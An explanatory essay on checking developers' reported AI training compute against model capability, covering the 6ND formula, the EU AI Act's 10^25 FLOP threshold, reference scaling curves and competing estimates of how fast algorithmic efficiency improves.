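# How algorithmic efficiency gains weaken capability-based checks of reported training compute

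## How a model's capability is used to check its reported training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as a multiplication or addition, and training the largest language models takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers know the figure for their own models, but everyone else mostly depends on what developers report. Regulators now base legal duties on training compute.

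One way to check a developer's reported training compute is to test the model's capability. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so there is reason to question a report of a small training run if the model does very well on hard tests. Evaluators can make this comparison without entering a data centre or reading the developer's code, as long as they have permission to test the model. But they also need a reliable estimate of how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and this keeps changing as algorithms, architectures and data improve.

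### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to shrink the errors. Each token costs about two operations per parameter for the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. Hence the standard estimate:

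F ≈ 6 × N × D

Here F is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the formula gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the same figure.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, networks with many parallel blocks, only a few of which process any given token. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token needs roughly as much training compute per token as an ordinary 40-billion-parameter model. Using the total parameter count in the formula would make the estimate ten times too high.

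Someone with hardware records can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full rated speed. In practice, workloads achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of rated speed, with about 50% common in training, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Chips also repeat some calculations because recomputing a result can be quicker than fetching it from memory, and a hardware count includes those repeats while 6ND leaves them out.

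Larger disagreements come from deciding what to count in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long main run on general text, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% (a 2024 figure, and developers have since put far more into reinforcement learning). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count nearly everything the developer spends on the project, including abandoned branches and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the final model learned from. It cites DeepSeek-V3 as a cautionary case because the developer reported direct costs under $6 million without including the teacher. A reported total can therefore be low because its author used a narrow definition, even if nobody lied, so a verifier needs to settle the definition before comparing figures.

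### Who asks for the figure

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may try to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

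Heim and Koessler prefer compute to more direct measures of risk mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, the calculation takes little effort, and cloud providers can help confirm it without seeing the model's design. They acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy, because it tracks prediction error, which tracks capability, which tracks risk, and each of these relationships is loose. They therefore want the threshold to act only as a first filter. At the prices they assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip rental, which is not much for a serious AI company. A company whose model is near the threshold has an obvious reason to prefer a number just below it.

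The threshold has not changed. Article 51(3), as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act that July, but in September the copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25.

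### From scaling laws to a reference curve

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error or score to its training compute, size or data. In one common form,

L = c / F^γ + h

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and h is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The constants c and γ are fitted to a series of training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same proportion.

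An outside checker seldom has the loss, and losses measured on different text do not compare well anyway. What the checker can get is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Percentages are awkward for this purpose because they run out at 0 and 100, so that a plot of score against the logarithm of compute tends to bend into an S. The usual repair is to convert the score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41 and 90% becomes 2.20. On that scale the S straightens out, and the relation becomes

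C = k log F + b

C is now the capability score in log-odds, and the logarithm is to base 10. The slope k is the amount a tenfold increase in compute adds to C. The term b sets the height of the line and reflects the recipe, which is everything about how the developer trained the model except the amount of compute, including the architecture, training method and data. A reference curve is this line fitted to models whose compute is known and used to infer the compute of another model.

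Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark results for 77 openly available models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's models of different sizes built to the same recipe. They reduced the results to a few underlying scores, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among models. Within families, that first score rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the line explained more than 90% of the variation. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because open families typically contain only three to five sizes, and it is easy to fit a line closely to so few points.

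The single line did not hold across model families. Ruan and colleagues found that training compute predicted how stronger models would do on harder tasks much less accurately than the benchmark-based scores did. They thought this was probably because a FLOP adds different amounts of capability in different families. This matters for verification because the model under suspicion will nearly always come from a different family than the models used to fit the curve.

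### Reading the curve backwards

The check itself is short:

1. Measure the model's capability, under the same test conditions as the models behind the curve.
2. Convert the result to C and solve the line for compute, which gives F = 10^((C − b) / k).
3. Compare this implied compute with the figure in the report.

Ruan and colleagues use the same algebra for a different purpose. They estimate how many training FLOP a model from a reference family, in their case Llama-2, would need to match another model, and they plot models on that scale whether or not anyone knows their true compute.

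For example, if k is 0.79, the slope from a published regression, tenfold compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, C. If a reference model with a trusted figure of 5 × 10^24 FLOP scores 50%, its C is zero, which fixes b at −19.51. If a second developer's model scores 60%, its C is 0.405. Dividing that by 0.79 gives 0.51, so the model's implied compute is 10^0.51 (about 3.3) times the reference model's, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer reported 6 × 10^24, the implied figure is 2.7 times the reported one, and the two fall on either side of the EU threshold.

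Errors in the score pass through the same formula. Near 50%, a two-point error, such as marking a true 50% as 52%, shifts the implied compute by a tolerable factor of about 1.26. Near the top of the scale, the S-curve flattens, so a few points correspond to a large difference in compute. With the same slope, the step from 90% to 92% doubles the implied compute, and the step from 96% to 98% multiplies it by eight. A benchmark that current models have nearly mastered is therefore useless for checking reported compute.

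The "same test conditions" are also hard to achieve. Ruan and colleagues used only plain pre-trained models in their main analysis to avoid complications from later tuning, but a regulator will more often test the finished product. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Comparing an enhanced model with a curve built from plain pre-trained ones could therefore wrongly suggest that its developer underreported training compute. Letting a model reason at length before it answers has a similar effect, because the extra computation happens after training and isn't included in the reported total.

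The developer may also influence the score. Heim and Koessler point out that a company could perhaps lower its result on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, and a company that has understated its compute would have a reason to do so. Benchmark questions that leak into the training data raise the score, and with it the implied compute, which can make an honest company look as if it has understated its compute.

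### Reports that are too low and reports that are too high

Under-reporting, where a developer used more compute than it says, is the case that matters for a threshold and the one where capability evidence is strongest. Heim and Koessler argue that, for a fixed architecture and training method, a developer cannot reduce training compute without making the model less capable. A model's measured capability therefore suggests a minimum amount of compute, and a report below that minimum needs an explanation.

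The explanation might be a false report or a better recipe. The minimum holds only for the recipe behind the curve, so a verifier who wants a true floor has to base b on the best recipe that anyone could have used, including unpublished ones. Heim and Koessler describe improvements in algorithmic efficiency as natural progress and not as an attempt at circumvention. That is fair as a comment on motives, but it does not help a verifier who has a benchmark score and a report, because natural progress and a false report produce the same gap.

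Over-reporting training compute could help a country evade an international agreement, although a company that does it only subjects itself to more regulation. Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting, in which inspectors add up a country's declared uses of its AI chips and check that the total accounts for nearly all of the chips' capacity. A country that declares twice the compute it used on a permitted model could use the other half to train a forbidden one. It might claim to have run the same job more times than it did, or submit code padded with unnecessary operations that it never ran.

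A capability test can only weakly detect over-reported compute. If a model performs below the curve for its declared compute, the developer may have overstated the compute. But the developer may equally have used poor data, botched the run, or deliberately trained a small model on far more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to operate. Wasted compute does not affect the score, so the score cannot show that the developer didn't use it. A very large shortfall would still be a good reason to ask for the training logs.

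### Where verification proposals put this evidence

People who design verification schemes for AI have mostly relied on methods other than capability checks. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, that developers keep a transcript of each training run which inspectors can partly re-run, and that governments track chips from the factory onwards. His scheme treats benchmark results as something a rule might limit ("no model above this score"), never as evidence of how much compute was used. He also notes that scaling laws could not yet reliably predict a model's capabilities, which makes them a poor basis for inferring compute from capability.

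Baker and colleagues build their system from six layers: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for things like power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Scaling laws come up late, in an appendix. When inspectors re-run parts of a training job to verify its records, they could also check whether the model's saved intermediate versions improve as scaling laws predict. Baker and colleagues list this in a table of fourteen possible constraints, and warn that such trends are imprecise and may hold only in a limited domain. They also list scaling-law checks among the defences against padded code, which they consider the hardest inflation trick to counter.

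So the leading proposals give capability evidence a minor role or none. Even the use that Baker and colleagues allow is narrower than the check described here. It involves checking the shape of improvement within one training run, where the recipe is known and fixed, rather than comparing one developer's model with a curve drawn from other developers' models.

That ranking seems right, but the better evidence mostly does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or stress-tested. Shavit estimates that catching a 10^25 FLOP training run anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, close to the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. That estimate assumes chips with built-in logging. By contrast, a regulator who receives a compute figure today can run a set of benchmarks this week.

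Shavit's scheme provides a rough benchmark for how precise the check must be. It is designed to catch only runs at least twice the permitted size, on the grounds that smaller violations may not gain the violator much. By that standard, a factor of 1.26 from scoring error is acceptable, but a factor of two or three from some other source would make the check too imprecise to use.

### The curve moves

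There is such a source, and it is b. The inversion returns effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the model's recipe relative to the older recipe behind the curve. The verifier wants training compute alone. If the recipe stayed fixed, the two would be equal, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. These improvements mostly raise b, though some may also change k.

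Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and reports that figure. Its training recipe is slightly better than the one used for the models the curve was fitted to, and adds 0.24 to the log-odds at any level of compute, enough to raise a score from 50% to 56%. The old curve then gives an implied compute of 1.2 × 10^25, which is double the true figure and above the EU threshold. A second developer uses the old recipe and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but reports 6 × 10^24. Both models get the same score and both developers report the same compute, so the verifier can't tell from the scores and reports which developer is lying. If the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, as one much-cited estimate suggests, a curve fitted in January will overestimate the honest developer's compute by a factor of two by September.

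## The estimate that training compute requirements halve every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A verifier could use this rate to correct an old reference curve, but the rate is much less certain than readers might assume from the round number.

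### Better algorithms as a multiplier

In symbols, the effective compute that a reference curve returns is

F_eff = G × F

where G is the efficiency of the recipe. A recipe that reaches the same capability as the older one with a third of the FLOP has a G of 3. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every T months, then after t months G = 2^(t/T). T is the halving time, which many papers call the doubling time of effective compute. With T at eight months, G reaches 2.8 after a year.

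On the reference curve, replacing F with G × F gives

C = k log F + (b + k log G)

so better algorithms raise the height of the line by k log G. This assumes that the new line runs parallel to the old one. If the new line is steeper, G depends on how much compute the developer uses, and no single multiplier will do.

Nobody observes G directly, so researchers usually estimate it as a remainder. They measure how far capability has risen, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that extra inputs don't explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of G.

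### The AlexNet measurement

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided the subtraction by retraining models. The two OpenAI researchers trained a series of image-recognition networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an earlier network from 2012. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could match that with 44 times less compute, because it required 22 times fewer passes over the images and half as many operations per pass. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

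They also combined this gain with the growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They described this part of their work as more speculative than the rest.

A fixed target makes the result easy to understand, but the measured gain depends on incidental choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The choice of target can matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated halving times for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, this time counting only the network's first guess. They got 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%.

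The method also can't measure the efficiency gain behind a capability that no earlier system had, because there is no older model to retrain. Hernandez and Brown thought this made their figure of 44 an underestimate of progress in image recognition, perhaps a large one. Regulators mostly care about models near the frontier, which have the fewest older models to compare with.

### Fitting a scaling law to 231 language models

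Ho and colleagues used statistics instead of retraining models. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and kept the 231 for which they could find a test score, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. The scores came from three long-established tests of text prediction. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank is an older collection of English text. Each score was a perplexity, e^L, where L is the loss, so a lower score is better.

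They started from a scaling law in which having too few parameters and having too little data cause separate errors:

L = h + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and h is again the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The other letters are constants to fit. They then added calendar time by treating better algorithms as if they enlarged the model and the dataset:

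N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which developers get more out of each parameter and each token. Substituting these into the scaling law gives the augmented version:

L = h + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the halving time in years is

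T = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

For a halving time of eight months, the two rates must add up to about 1.04.

The researchers compared about 90 variants of this law, which differed in which constants could vary between tests, whether efficiency improved for parameters, data or both, and whether progress changed the exponents α and β. They chose among them using leave-one-out cross-validation, which meant fitting each variant to all the language models except one, predicting the missing result, and repeating this for every model. Their preferred variant let A and B differ between tests but used the same exponents and rates of progress for all three tests. It explained about 91% of the variation in the results it predicted. Another variant predicted slightly better, but it had more parameters to fit and gave a separate rate of progress for each test.

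Variants with no algorithmic progress had a mean squared error of about 0.064, clearly worse than the preferred variant's 0.048. So a model's date helps predict its loss, even after accounting for its size and data. Variants in which progress changed only the exponents did about as badly as those with no progress. This gives some support to assuming that better algorithms change the height of a reference curve but not its slope, at least for the mostly small models in this dataset.

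A simpler variant used only total compute and the date, much as a capability check does. Its predictions were worse than the preferred variant's, and it gave halving times of one to five months, which the researchers considered implausible. They attribute this to total compute ignoring the balance between parameters and training data. A model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens would count as equal to a model with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens. Nobody trains models as unbalanced as the first, but the ratio of tokens to parameters in the dataset did vary by more than five orders of magnitude. A verifier who has only a reported total must use a compute-only curve, and will therefore attribute some of the effect of poor balance to bad algorithms.

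The eight-month figure also measures something slightly different from operations, the unit used for a regulator's threshold. In the preferred variant, D is the size of the dataset, however many times the developer trained on it, while a compute report counts the operations used in every pass. When Ho and colleagues used tokens processed instead, the median halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22 months. They had good reason to prefer dataset size, because repeated passes over the same text bring diminishing returns and some older papers reported hundreds of passes.

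### Why the published interval widened

Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about eight months in their March 2024 preprint, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and Epoch AI repeated that range in its public summary. The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, kept the eight-month estimate but gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The uncertainty grew by more than the two ranges suggest, because a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval for the same estimate.

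| Halving time in months | Preprint, 95% interval | NeurIPS version, 95% interval | NeurIPS version, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred variant | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several variants pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |

The intervals in the two abstracts differ mostly because they come from different rows. The preprint's abstract gave the interval for the preferred variant, 5 to 14 months, which assumes that this variant is right. The NeurIPS abstract gave the pooled interval, which also accounts for differences among the variants' estimates. The body of the preprint already included a pooled interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so anyone who quoted 5 to 14 months left out uncertainty that the researchers had already measured.

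The pooled interval also widened. Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors, which moved the results by less than the uncertainty they had already reported. They also changed their pooling method. The preprint had combined the ten best pairings of a variant with a regularisation strength (a setting that discourages extreme parameter values), so one variant could be counted several times. The NeurIPS version used each variant once, at its best regularisation strength, to better represent the disagreement between variants.

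A halving time of 5 to 14 months means that compute requirements fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. The range of 2 to 22 months corresponds to yearly factors from 1.5 to 64. The researchers were sceptical of the fastest rates. They also tried a more direct method, which was to find later models that matched an earlier model's perplexity and compare how much compute each had used. The halving time was 11.7 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, an NVIDIA model from 2019, and 16.6 months for models that matched a later system called ALiBi. They didn't rely on these figures, because few models qualified and the result depends on which earlier model one picks. But within this dataset, a halving time of a year or more seems more plausible than one of two months.

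### How much of the improvement came from compute

If the estimated rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed slightly under two-thirds of that growth.

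No pair of models in the dataset shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. Ho and colleagues warned that some innovations help only large models, while others stop being useful as models grow. A later study that tried to reproduce the gain experimentally attributed much of it to scale.

They also used the fitted law to estimate how much parameters, data and algorithms each contributed to the improvement from an older model to a newer one. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the changes are added, so they calculated the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over all possible orders. By this measure, 60–95% of the improvement came from more compute and data, and 5–40% from algorithms. The algorithmic share was about 24% between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and about 7% between a 2018 transformer (the architecture behind most current language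 models) and GPT-3. The researchers offered the figures for individual pairs only as illustrations.

This is mildly encouraging for capability checks. If algorithms had accounted for most of the progress, one could infer little about a model's compute from its score, even among models released in the same month.

The researchers could not determine how much of the gain came from better use of parameters and how much from better use of data. When they refitted the scaling law to resampled versions of the dataset, a higher rate of improvement for one usually came with a lower rate for the other, and neither rate was statistically significant alone. Only the combined rate was reasonably stable across the resampled datasets.

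### Compute and calendar time rose together

Newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, so a fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Suppose that the best models gain 1.0 in log-odds per year while their training compute quadruples. With a slope k of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute accounts for 0.48 of the gain. Algorithms account for the remaining 0.52, which makes them 4.6 times more efficient each year, a halving time of about five months. With a slope of 1.2, compute accounts for 0.72, and algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.7 per year, a halving time of almost 16 months. If every model followed the trend exactly, both slopes would fit the data equally well.

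Models that depart from the trend, such as a small model trained recently with the latest methods, can settle the matter, but there are few of them. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of the work on computer vision, notes that more such models would help the analysis substantially, but that techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale. Developers therefore have little reason to perfect small models, which makes compute look more important than it is.

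### Whitfill's objection

Models that depart from the trend can also bias the estimate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the augmented scaling law treats every developer in a given year as having equally good algorithms. A leading company's algorithms plainly differ in quality from a university group's. These differences would only add noise if they were unrelated to how much compute each developer used, but developers usually test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding the size of the final run.

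He worked through a simplified case in which only data limits performance. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β × g × t − β × ε

where g is the true yearly rate of progress and ε is a developer's algorithmic advantage over the average for that year. The fit by Ho and colleagues has no ε, so its effect leaks into the other terms. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit gives data some of the credit that belongs to algorithms. The estimate of β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the errors go the other way.

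Either pattern is plausible. A company with a strong data-engineering team may also know more about algorithms, but a company whose algorithms already put it in the lead may see no point in paying for a larger run.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The fit gave a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithmic advantage was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautioned that these numbers depend heavily on his assumption about how much developers differ.

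He also found a hint that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while holding algorithms fixed gave a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Since β is in the denominator of the rate, a first-pass correction would reduce the rate to about a ninth of the estimate. The halving time would then be about six years instead of eight months, and a year-old reference curve would be off by only 12%.

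That correction is probably much too large. Whitfill himself said that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested one such reason. About 80% of their models with known compute fell between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which rival scaling laws have similar slopes and are hard to tell apart. A six-year halving time is also hard to reconcile with their direct comparisons, which gave 11.7 and 16.6 months without using β.

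The objection has held up. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and agreed that his formula's assumption of equal algorithms was clearly false. Whitfill had also found a bug in the paper's code, but it made little difference. Ho still believes that compute requirements fall several-fold each year, partly because different methods support this conclusion, although he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

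Agreement between methods supports the estimate less than it seems to, because Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate drawn from models that developers chose to build. He suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or studying an outside event that changes how much compute developers use without changing their algorithms.

A verifier's own curve has the same weakness. If the developers with the best recipes also train with the most compute, the fitted slope k will be too steep, and the check will understate the difference in compute between two models.

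### What the eight-month figure leaves out

Ho and colleagues measured progress in pre-training only. They left out later improvements, such as fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason step by step, and excluded models trained by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. All of these methods can raise a benchmark score.

Ho and colleagues also measured how well models predict text, mostly from Wikipedia, rather than how well they solve problems. A verifier who applies the eight-month rate to benchmark scores assumes that the two improve at the same rate. Even for text prediction, the effect of different training data can be mistaken for better algorithms. One year of progress at the estimated rate lowers perplexity by about 10%. When another group added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, its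 perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to almost four years of progress. Ho and colleagues doubted that this had distorted their result much, since about 85% of their models had trained on the training portions of the datasets used for testing, and a fit to those models alone gave a halving time of 5.7 months. But they acknowledged that their method could not separate better data from algorithms that use data more efficiently.

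The law also assumes a constant rate of progress. The researchers tested this by splitting the data at different years and found a pronounced change only for a split at 2017, when progress appeared to speed up. They had too little data to rule out smaller changes, and the dataset ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Most of the models also used less than 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU threshold, so applying the rate to a model that regulators care about means extrapolating in both time and size. Estimates from newer benchmarks reduce the extrapolation in time, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a very wide range.

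## Newer estimates, and which rate a verifier needs

Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a year or two, so current benchmarks can be used to measure efficiency gains only over short periods. FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics test, cannot be used to compare GPT-2 with recent reasoning models because GPT-2 would score zero. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, cannot be used either, because the recent models would get nearly everything right.

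*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets round this by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ converts log-odds back into a score, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models with scores on both an old benchmark and a newer one put both benchmarks on the same scale. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and set WinoGrande's difficulty to zero. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the researchers could later relate the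 capability scores to both without circular reasoning.

### Slope first, then height

They used the same line as the reference curve, C = k log F + b, but with a natural logarithm. Here k is the gain in C when compute grows by a factor of about 2.72, not tenfold. If two models have equal capability but their lines have heights b₁ and b₂, then

F₁ / F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / k)

which turns a rise in b into a fall in compute, provided one knows k.

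The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues had trouble separating better algorithms from extra compute, because both grew over the same years. The newer method avoids much of this by estimating k from models of different sizes within one family. They share a recipe, so the differences in capability should come from compute. Three families had enough data (Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), and their average slope was 0.168. With that slope fixed, the researchers calculated b for every model and tracked it among the most capable models of each date, leaving out models trained by distillation. It rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly fall in compute was

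exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

This is a halving time of between four and five months, a little over half the eight months of the older estimate.

The average combines very different estimates from the model families. LLaMA, with a slope of 0.18, gives a fivefold yearly fall, while LLaMA 2 gives fourfold with a slope of 0.20 and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold with a slope of 0.12. A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways, because it leaves more of the improvement to b and the formula then divides that larger remainder by a smaller k. The estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year once the statistical uncertainty within each family is included, and at a rate of 1 a reference curve would never need correcting.

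The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but could not explain it. They kept the result because, as far as they knew, the smaller models in that family were not distilled. That was probably right, but it makes the central estimate depend heavily on twelve models from one developer.

### The rate has to match the slope

The paper's appendix includes other variants that matter to a verifier. In one, the researchers estimated k from all models with known compute, regardless of family, which gave a steeper slope of 0.22 and a yearly fall of only 2.7 times, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.5. They regarded the slope as biased upwards, because fitting one line to all the models attributes some of the gains from better recipes to compute.

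But a verifier's reference curve will usually be a pooled line, because few developers publish a whole family of models with trusted compute figures. Suppose capability rose by 0.55 in a year, and the verifier wants to know how much more compute this year's best models used than last year's. With the pooled slope, effective compute rose by exp(0.55 / 0.22), or about 12 times. Dividing by the matching efficiency gain of 2.7 leaves a 4.5-fold rise in actual training compute. With the family slope, effective compute rose 26-fold, and dividing by the matching gain of 6 also leaves about 4.5. Both results are reasonably close to the fivefold yearly growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the most compute-intensive models.

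A published rate of progress is usable only with the slope that produced it. A verifier who reads effective compute off the pooled line and divides by the better-known sixfold figure gets a 2.1-fold rise, less than half the true one, and would accept a report that omitted half the compute. The opposite mixture gives a nearly tenfold rise and would make honest developers appear to have underreported their compute.

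Another variant tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. Their efficiency improved by a factor of about 9 a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. Keeping distilled models in the data barely changed the main result, which came out at a factor of about 5 a year. This helps verifiers somewhat, because they often can't tell from public information whether a developer used distillation.

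The researchers also matched models directly by finding the first model in a narrow band of capability, then looking for later models that reached the same band with less compute. The compute needed fell by a median of 10 times a year, but the figure for individual bands ranged from 2 to 400 times. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating from that pair gives an improvement of 5^12 times, or about 240 million times, per year.

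### Catching up and moving the frontier

Direct matching measures catch-up progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that an earlier model had. Frontier progress is how far improved training recipes raise the best available capability for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress is easier to observe because it requires only release dates, scores and compute figures. Measuring frontier progress directly would require knowing how an old recipe would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it.

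Catch-up could be faster for several reasons. Once a strong model exists, developers can use its outputs to train smaller ones. Competitors also learn that the goal is reachable, and often something about how to reach it. The first model to reach a capability may also have used compute wastefully, because its developer was in a hurry or had compute to spare, in which case some of the later saving comes from removing that waste. However, if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns near the frontier, a better training recipe there could have the same effect as multiplying compute by an especially large factor.

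The highest well-known estimate of catch-up comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.

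Twelve of the thirteen thresholds had enough models to fit a line. The median slope was 1.21 orders of magnitude per year, meaning that the compute required fell 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, choosing the weights by judgement, partly based on how many models each line was fitted to. The weighted mean was 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, or 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

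The weighted mean depends heavily on the threshold at 45, which has a slope of about 30,000-fold a year. Leaving it out lowers the mean from 57 to about 25. Scher gave no weight to the thresholds from 50 upwards, where few models qualified and the measured falls were between 2-fold and 11-fold. These choices barely change the median, so it is the better number to quote.

Scher checked the trend against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, an 11-fold reduction that is close to what a 60-fold yearly rate predicts. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it needed about 60 million output tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. When Scher compared the two base models, before the later training that teaches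 them to follow instructions and reason, their capabilities were very close. The newer base model still needed much less training compute for equal performance, but some of the finished model's advantage came from the compute it uses to answer, which a training report leaves out.

### What critics made of the 60-fold figure

One commenter argued that the result came mostly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have been trained with enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient recipes. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim but noted that the drop in the mean was still big for removing two models.

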